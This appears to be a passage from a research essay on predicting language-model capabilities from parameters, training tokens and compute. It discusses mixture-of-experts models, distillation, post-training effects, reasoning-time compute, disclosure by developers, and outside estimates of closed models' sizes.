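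Treating parameters and tokens as separate inputs also lets a developer work out how to divide a compute budget between them. For instruction following, Maia Polo and colleagues calculated that the best use of 10²¹ FLOPs is to train a model with 0.16 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. At 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, the best choice is 2.15 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Above that budget, all additional compute goes into parameters, but only because the researchers capped tokens at the largest number in their data.

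Compute seems to be a more stable measure of scale than parameter count when comparing models of different ages. Zhang and colleagues estimated the MMLU-Pro score that 98% of 13-billion-parameter models fall below. This ceiling rose from 0.15 for the earliest models in their data to 0.52 for the latest. But when they fitted the same kind of ceiling to compute, the share of models below it in the next period was within two percentage points of 98%. Training small models on more tokens would explain both results, although the two analyses cover different dates.

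### Mixture-of-experts models and distillation

Many recent models have more than one parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 20 billion of them per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute depends on the 20 billion active parameters and is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Counting all 400 billion would wrongly give 2.4 × 10²⁵.

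The total parameter count still matters for some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%, probably because all the sub-networks store facts.

On the general factor, however, mixture-of-experts models in *AI Cartography* scored 0.84 units lower than other models with the same parameter count. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.05 units, so the gap is equivalent to having about a sixth as many parameters. If the counts are totals, as they appear to be, predictions based on total size would considerably overestimate these models' general ability.

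Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, causes a different problem, because the usual formula counts only the small model's training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that the least compute a major developer had used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling it. The recorded 10^21.4 FLOPs is only enough to train a model of Minitron's size on about 100 billion tokens, so the figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

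### Post-training

*AI Cartography* also estimates how different kinds of post-training relate to each ability at a given model size. The table shows the general factor and three of the benchmark-specific factors, which describe what remains after accounting for general ability.

| Characteristic | General | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more parameters | 1.05 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
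| Instruction tuning or chat template | −0.22 | 1.82 | 0.29 | −1.03 |
| Chat training (such as learning from human preferences) | −1.05 | −0.84 | −0.92 | 0.52 |
| Tuning for a specific domain | −1.16 | −0.80 | −0.43 | 0.39 |
| Merged models | −0.65 | −0.79 | −0.58 | 0.41 |
| Pretraining only | −1.19 | −0.86 | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| Continued pretraining | −1.51 | −1.05 | −0.74 | 0.72 |

Instruction tuning has by far the largest coefficient for IFEval, while the coefficient for size is close to zero. A forecaster who knows only a model's size would therefore miss most of what is specific to instruction following. The instruction-tuning coefficient for IFEval was very stable across samples of questions, with a reliability of 0.99. Instruction tuning may impair reasoning over long stories, since its coefficient for MuSR is negative, but the reliability of that coefficient was only 0.47.

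The rows from chat training to continued pretraining are easiest to interpret when compared with one another. Chat models score 0.14 units higher on the general factor than models with pretraining only, although both coefficients are negative. These figures are not causal effects, because developers choose which models to tune and how.

The categories also don't account for how much post-training a model received. This omission has become serious as developers have expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI got better results from GPT-5 with a smaller final training run because it emphasized post-training more.

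The capability estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show that compute alone would have poorly predicted the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has an estimated capability of 2.09, and GPT-5 has 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. Capability rises by an average of 0.39 units in that paper for each tenfold increase in compute, so at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

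### Compute spent while answering

Part of GPT-5's lead comes from the high reasoning setting, which makes the model work longer on each question. Scores vary with this setting even though parameter count and training compute stay the same, so any scaling law based only on those two quantities predicts the same score for every setting.

Maia Polo and colleagues accurately forecast the results of repeated attempts at MATH problems, which suggests one way to include this compute. But their forecasts count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer. The forecasts also do not apply directly to reasoning models, which use the extra compute on one long solution whose later steps depend on the earlier ones.

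The benefit of longer answers varies by task. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode on the factual questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from −11.0 to +17.3 points, but did not help with the most obscure facts. Reasoning can only help a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on how much compute these models used to answer questions. When they included the models, training compute accounted for less of the progress among the best models, but it was still the largest factor.

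### What developers disclose and outsiders estimate

For the leading closed models, forecasters usually do not know even the basic measures of scale. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities, scores 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell 17 points in a year to 41, partly because the researchers made the indicators stricter. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, including size.

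Outsiders can infer size from a model's price and speed, but they have to guess which hardware and software the developer uses. According to Li, this leaves an uncertainty of at least a factor of two. Li's alternative is to measure how many obscure facts a model knows. Across 93 open models of known size, ten times more parameters added 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. Reversing this relationship gives an estimate of a closed model's size:

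| Model | Estimated parameters (trillions) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 to 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

A five-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimated size, so small changes in a model's behavior can greatly alter the estimate. Li attributes the low estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 to more frequent refusals to answer, not to a smaller model. The intervals also understate the uncertainty of estimates above 1 trillion parameters, because only two of the open models were that large.

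Estimates of training compute have similar problems. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI assumes, for example, that the hardware runs at 15% to 35% of its maximum speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. For some models, researchers estimate compute from benchmark results. Epoch AI's list of large models includes a low-precision estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for Claude 3 Opus, "imputed from benchmark scores".

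Such a figure can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, since it was itself derived from scores. Li's size estimates have the same weakness. Li's method will overestimate the size of a model that stores unusually many facts for its size, and that model will probably also do well on other knowledge tests. Adding the estimated size to a forecast would then appear to improve it even if adding the true size would not.

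Random errors have the opposite effect. If 90% of size estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the true value, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on a log10 scale. If the models' true sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, the fitted effect of size will be about 27% too small.

### Capability at fixed compute

Recent work nevertheless finds that capability clearly rises with compute on average. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an estimate from Epoch AI's research that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural log of training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper applies the same figure to better training methods, which assumes that they multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

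Mertens and colleagues show how much individual models depart from such an average. They combined Leaderboard results with data on closed models, 809 models in all, released from October 2022 to March 2025. They then fitted

log(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where s is the MMLU-Pro score after correcting for guessing. The developer effect resembles the efficiency term for each family, except that all of a company's families share it.

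Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained even after accounting for period and developer. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this unexplained variation scored as well as a model at the 10th percentile with 41 times more compute. Two models with equal compute, from the same company and period, could therefore score 0.35 and 0.65. On the hardest MATH problems, the factor was 186 instead of 41.

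Efficiency also differed by developer, with Microsoft about 61 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Microsoft's figure may be too high because it leaves out the compute used to generate training text for the Phi models.

According to the same study, compute matters most for the best models, and it accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5. The log-odds of a correct answer were 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B. Compute contributed 2.9 to this difference, period and developer effects together contributed 1.0, and the part these factors don't explain was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5.

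These shares depend on two uncertain numbers. The first is the slope, which was 0.79 across all 809 models but 0.47 among the major developers' models with above-median compute. Using the lower slope would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.7.

The second is GPT-4.5's compute, which Mertens and colleagues put at 10^27.6 FLOPs (about 4 × 10²⁷), based on an outside estimate. This looks high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10²⁷ as the amount GPT-5 would have needed to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a leading 2026 model, probably Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of compute would fall by 0.8 and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from this source,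 Mertens and colleagues still found that compute was the main driver of progress among the best models.

### Which results carry over to newer models

Most tests of separating scale from capability, including Kearns's, use open models released by March 2025. The finding that known scores predict other scores well does not depend on those models. BenchPress was about as accurate on its August 2026 table as on the earlier one.

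The relationship between size and factual knowledge has also held over time. Li fitted accuracy to model size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if knowledge per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, the rate Li cites for reasoning benchmarks.

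The relationship between scale and mathematics scores has changed. Zhang and colleagues' ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on the hardest MATH problems. Their compute-based ceilings, fitted to Leaderboard models, still lay above the best scores of the 2,400 additional open models on most benchmarks, with MATH the main exception. An effect of size or compute estimated from early mathematics scores would therefore predict the scores of current models poorly.

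Zhang and colleagues also reduced the scores to principal components. The first three explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute. This is a reason to keep scale and capability separate in newer data too, since a measure of scale would be a poor predictor of the other two components.

Forecasts of a model's score from compute alone need the most revision. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that, on two benchmarks, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older models trained with the same compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of 7 to 1,300 over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026. The stable ceilings on knowledge tests suggest that no single correction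 would suit every benchmark.

Testing a smaller model from a new family corrects much of this error only if the larger model has similar post-training and uses similar compute per answer. If only the larger model gets extensive reinforcement learning, the forecast will be too low.

It is not yet known whether adding size improves a forecast that already uses scores for reasoning models. Researchers could test this on open model families with published sizes, such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, by running each model with several limits on the length of its reasoning. They could then compare forecasts made from a few known scores with and without total parameters, active parameters, training tokens and the compute used to answer. Developers of closed models would need to publish these figures for the same test, because the available estimates are too imprecise or come from the scores themselves.
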